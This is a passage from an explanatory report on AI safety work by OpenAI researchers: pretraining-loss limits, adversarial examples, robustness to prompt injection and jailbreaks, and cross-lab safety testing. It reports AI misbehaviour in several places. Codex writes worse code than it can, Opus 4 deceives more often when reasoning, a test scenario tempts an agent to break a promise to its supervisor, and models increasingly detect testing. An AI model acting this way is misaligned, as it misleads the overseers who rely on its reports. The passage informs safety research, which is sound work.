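There may not be much time to settle these points. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would take two and a half months, and a fall to 0.68 would take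 four. At the older rate, they would take about a year and a half and almost two and a half years.

The newer rate rests on less than a year of data, and its cause is disputed. Pachocki thinks that AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) instead attributes the fall so far to human research. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research at once. If that is right, the fall should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The next few models should help to settle the dispute.

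### Objections to a limit on loss

Pachocki himself names four difficulties with the measure: labs' scores are hard to compare, no one can tell from a score which dangers to test for, the measure excludes progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Part of the comparison problem is that a model's score depends on how many tokens it splits a text into. Suppose two models give a text the same overall probability, so that the negative logarithms add up to 80 for both. If the first splits the text into 100 tokens, it scores 80 / 100 = 0.80. If the second splits it into 130, it scores 80 / 130 = 0.62. The second is past Pachocki's 0.68 and the first is well short of it, even though they predict the text equally well. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI,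 so a naive limit would bind Anthropic first.

Dividing by the number of characters can fix this. If the text has 400 characters, both models get 0.20. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to such criticism that the adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Manheim still considers it bad manners for a company that wants a common rule to leave its rivals to explain why the rule has to change to be fair.

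The same issue may affect OpenAI's own curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company changed how it splits text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that the test text is small.

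Deliberate cheating would be harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, so it would pass any limit. An auditor would catch that trick, but a lab could also train on data that worsens the score in ways that are hard to undo, or train for something other than predicting the next token. In some of these cases it would be unclear whether the lab was cheating.

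The best-supported objection is that reinforcement learning does not affect the score. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz interprets the whole curve the same way. Because it hardly changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning.

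Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to quantify this using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true at the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would be, especially if a cap led every lab to shift its effort to the kinds of training the cap didn't restrict.

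Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised that incentive in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One, as Lorica summarises it, is that labs would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Pachocki had warned in September that reinforcement learning towards very hard goals can teach a model to bend its values, so a limit on loss alone would encourage the training that worries him. His proposal therefore depends heavily on the "other measurements" he would use alongside loss.

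A limit on finished models would also let labs keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the rule, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly, so they would add limits on research into pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, prefers caps on computing power and doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. That doubt also applies to Pachocki's milestone, because a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could exist without being reliable. Without a theory of generalisation, the only way to judge its reliability is by testing, which models can increasingly detect.

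Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think such a party could easily make a shared test text, and that labs could amend a flawed standard later. But they expect the limit to have only a modest effect, since they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

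Altman backed the idea at once and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. According to Stanciuc, he wrote on X that shared limits would help keep AI safe and under control. In the same post, which Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that discussing perplexity could advance the safety standards that labs had agreed to establish under the White House Accords. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve alongside his objections, and wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures.

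## Wojciech Zaremba's safety work and the views of other alumni

Zaremba runs a grant programme meant to help the rest of society cope with what AI developers build, while Pachocki wants those developers to agree on limits. Before that, Zaremba worked for years on robots, code-writing models and reasoning models. His most cited work on how AI fails predates OpenAI.

### Why tiny changes fool a neural network

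Zaremba worked at Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory while writing his doctorate. He was the second author of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which has over 19,000 citations according to the University of Warsaw. The team searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified photograph that would make a network misclassify it, and found changes too small for a person to notice. Other networks, including ones trained on different photographs, often misclassified the same altered images.

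The team did not settle the cause. A year later two of its members, Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy, and their colleague Jonathon Shlens proposed an explanation that applies even to a very simple classifier. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier outputs "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A photograph of a cat has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and it scores 5. Darkening each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, and brightening each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, lowers the score by 0.001 per pixel, or 10 in total. The score is now −5 and the classifier outputs "dog", although each pixel has changed by only a hundredth of its range.

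Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.1, because the increases and decreases would mostly cancel out. The attack works because every change pushes the score in the same direction. Real networks aren't linear, but many behave almost linearly for very small changes.

The standard defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, while adversarial training minimises the average of the worst errors an attacker could cause with alterations from a set the developers chose in advance. This takes a lot of computing power and protects mainly against attacks that somebody has already thought of.

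### From robots to reasoning models

At OpenAI, Zaremba first led the robotics work. In 2019 his team presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The team trained it in a simulator, randomly varying friction, weight and other conditions so that the real world would seem like one more variation. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts after a moderate scramble and 20% after the hardest. Zaremba later closed the team and explained in a 2021 podcast interview that other fields offered far more training data.

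He moved to working on models that write code. He is the last author of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, the model behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The paper includes an early example of misalignment in a commercial model. When the code in a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, because it had learned to continue the text rather than help the user.

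Zaremba later started the team that shapes the personality of OpenAI's models and began work that led to its reasoning models, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. The University of Warsaw also credits him with leading a team that developed ChatGPT.

### Does more reasoning make a model harder to fool?

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the problem Zaremba had worked on in 2013, inputs designed to fool a model, and studied it in language models. They quoted the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said that his field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". They asked whether a reasoning model becomes harder to fool if it reasons for longer.

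The team tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much computing power the models used for reasoning and how much effort the attacker put in. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem while ignoring a passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another task, the model had to use a web page to answer a factual question, and the attacker had planted instructions in the page.

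On most of these tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attackers who put in more effort did better, so the model needed more reasoning to resist them. The fall did not always start at once. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, for example, a model with very little reasoning failed to work that out. Longer reasoning also usually makes a model better at ordinary tasks, while many other defences often make it worse.

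Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The team then tried the successful prompts at the other reasoning levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

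The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The levels in between are hard to tell apart, and small differences mean little because each percentage comes from only 80 prompts.

More reasoning did not help when the rules were unclear. The team had an automated attacker reword requests for help with wrongdoing, such as plagiarism. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. The reworded requests often asked for information with both good and bad uses, and even human judges struggled to agree on whether an answer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attributed the attacker's success to a mismatch between the grading and the model's rules rather than a failure of robustness. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that more reasoning improves robustness is still weakest for the requests that most resemble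 real misuse.

Zaremba and his co-authors compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot fix a vague one. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found the same benefit in smaller open models, but it reversed when outsiders could see the reasoning. This can happen because longer reasoning has more chances to reveal something harmful. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, 100 steps have about a 10% chance and 1,000 steps have about a 63% chance. Hiding the chain of thought, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, therefore protects against this risk as well as copying by competitors.

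*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) showed that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. Developers would therefore still need adversarial training, although Zaremba's team had obtained its results without adding any.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model because these would have interfered with the tests.

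The two Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on one test of keeping a password secret. Another test used 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 variations designed to get around a model's rules. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff checked many of the answers by hand and attributed most of the gap to errors by the automatic grader.

The models differed more on factual questions. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more. On a second set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so much of the difference came from how often they guessed.

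OpenAI also tested the models on 13 invented scenarios that tempted them to deceive people, running each scenario 100 times. In one, an AI agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then faced a situation where using it would bring a much better result. The results barely differed between the two companies' models.

These results complicate Zaremba's finding from January. Longer reasoning can help a model recognise a trick, but Opus 4 deceived people more often with reasoning on than off, and the Claude models did better without reasoning in one test of resistance to manipulation.

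The comparison probably favored Anthropic's models, because OpenAI had developed many of the tests by searching for weaknesses in its own. Lawfare pointed out that the exercise covered only publicly released models, so it could not reveal dangers before release.

OpenAI argues that testing by a rival can find gaps that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in unusual situations, such as whistleblowing, and found room for improvement in how they handled misuse and flattery. In his June 2026 essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba argues that companies already invest heavily in model safety, but that society also needs independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to check that companies use them safely. Rival labs have the skills to do this work, but they are not independent.

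Earlier in 2026 the two companies had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, a plan The Information revealed in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped them for unknown reasons.

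Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests that legal liability makes such deals unstable. If a company releases a model despite a rival's written warning, the warning becomes evidence against the company. Companies can avoid this risk by staying out, so he expects cross-testing to last only if a rule requires it of everyone. He also worries that a tester could learn trade secrets or use a model's answers to train a cheaper one. This worry is less convincing under the reported terms, because paying customers could already query the same models. Finally, he warns that two dominant labs could certify each other and raise the barriers for smaller competitors without making AI much safer.

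In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies also planned a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would provide the industry coordination that Zaremba wants, but it would not be independent of the companies.

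### AI resilience

Zaremba discussed the future of AI with Altman and Szymon Sidor at the University of Warsaw in 2023. In the autumn 2025 livestream, Pachocki explained OpenAI's research goals and Zaremba presented AI resilience, which he compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. In March 2026 he left frontier research to run the resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit.

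His June essay defines resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI", so that society can get the most benefit from it. This means many separate protections, run by different institutions. In the same way, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes made cities safer from fire, and insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing made electricity safer.

The programme starts with four areas:

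- Protection against engineered pandemics, with a preference for measures that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks.
- Computer security for important organisations that can't afford to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.
- The safety of AI models themselves, including independent evaluation and alignment research.
- Research into how AI affects young people's learning, development and relationships.

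Heath links the programme to a budget of $25 billion, but that sum covers both resilience and the OpenAI Foundation's work on life sciences and disease. Zaremba does not say in his essay how the money is divided between them, and he gives no end date. The Foundation expected to spend more than $1 billion across several programmes over the following year, and was finalising over $130 million in resilience grants. Zaremba does not name the recipients, and in October the Foundation still presented his essay on its home page as the programme's latest news.

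Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as only one part of the problem. He told Heath that even the safest models would not solve job losses. He argued that "there is no way to align fire" or electricity, and that society must be resilient to the results.

Heath reads the word "resilience" as a sign that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable, something for people to withstand. The comparison with fire works for accidents and misuse, since a building code protects people no matter who starts the fire. It works less well for another danger Zaremba lists, models that deceive people or pursue their own goals, because such models, unlike fire, could look for gaps in the safeguards.

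Zaremba's emphasis here differs from that of Pachocki, who considers alignment the core problem of AI research. Both want to defend critical infrastructure, prepare for engineered pathogens, and have outside checks on AI companies. But Zaremba observes that society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, and has only years to do the same for AI. He concludes that it must build its defences faster. Pachocki, writing three months later, concludes that developers may also have to slow down.

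### Jerry Tworek and Core Automation

Jerry Tworek, who reportedly studied mathematics at the University of Warsaw, joined OpenAI in 2019. He worked with Zaremba on the robot hand and is the second author of the Codex paper. He later became a vice-president of research and ran the reasoning models team. He was in the core group behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

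Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026. He wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he said was no longer possible at a company that prioritized measures such as user growth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. The risk he meant was of failed experiments, not of harm from AI. He also complained that the big labs were all building nearly identical technology, which pushed researchers towards short-term wins.

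He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, could arrive by 2029. He expects it to depend mainly on models that learn continuously. Such models could make safety testing harder, because tests done before release would be a less reliable guide to the behavior of a model that kept changing afterwards.

The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that his new company aims to be "the most automated AI lab in the world" and is starting by automating its own research. This is close to the recursive self-improvement that Pachocki considers the wrong course for the field as a whole. The company is also looking for learning methods beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss might not cover such methods.
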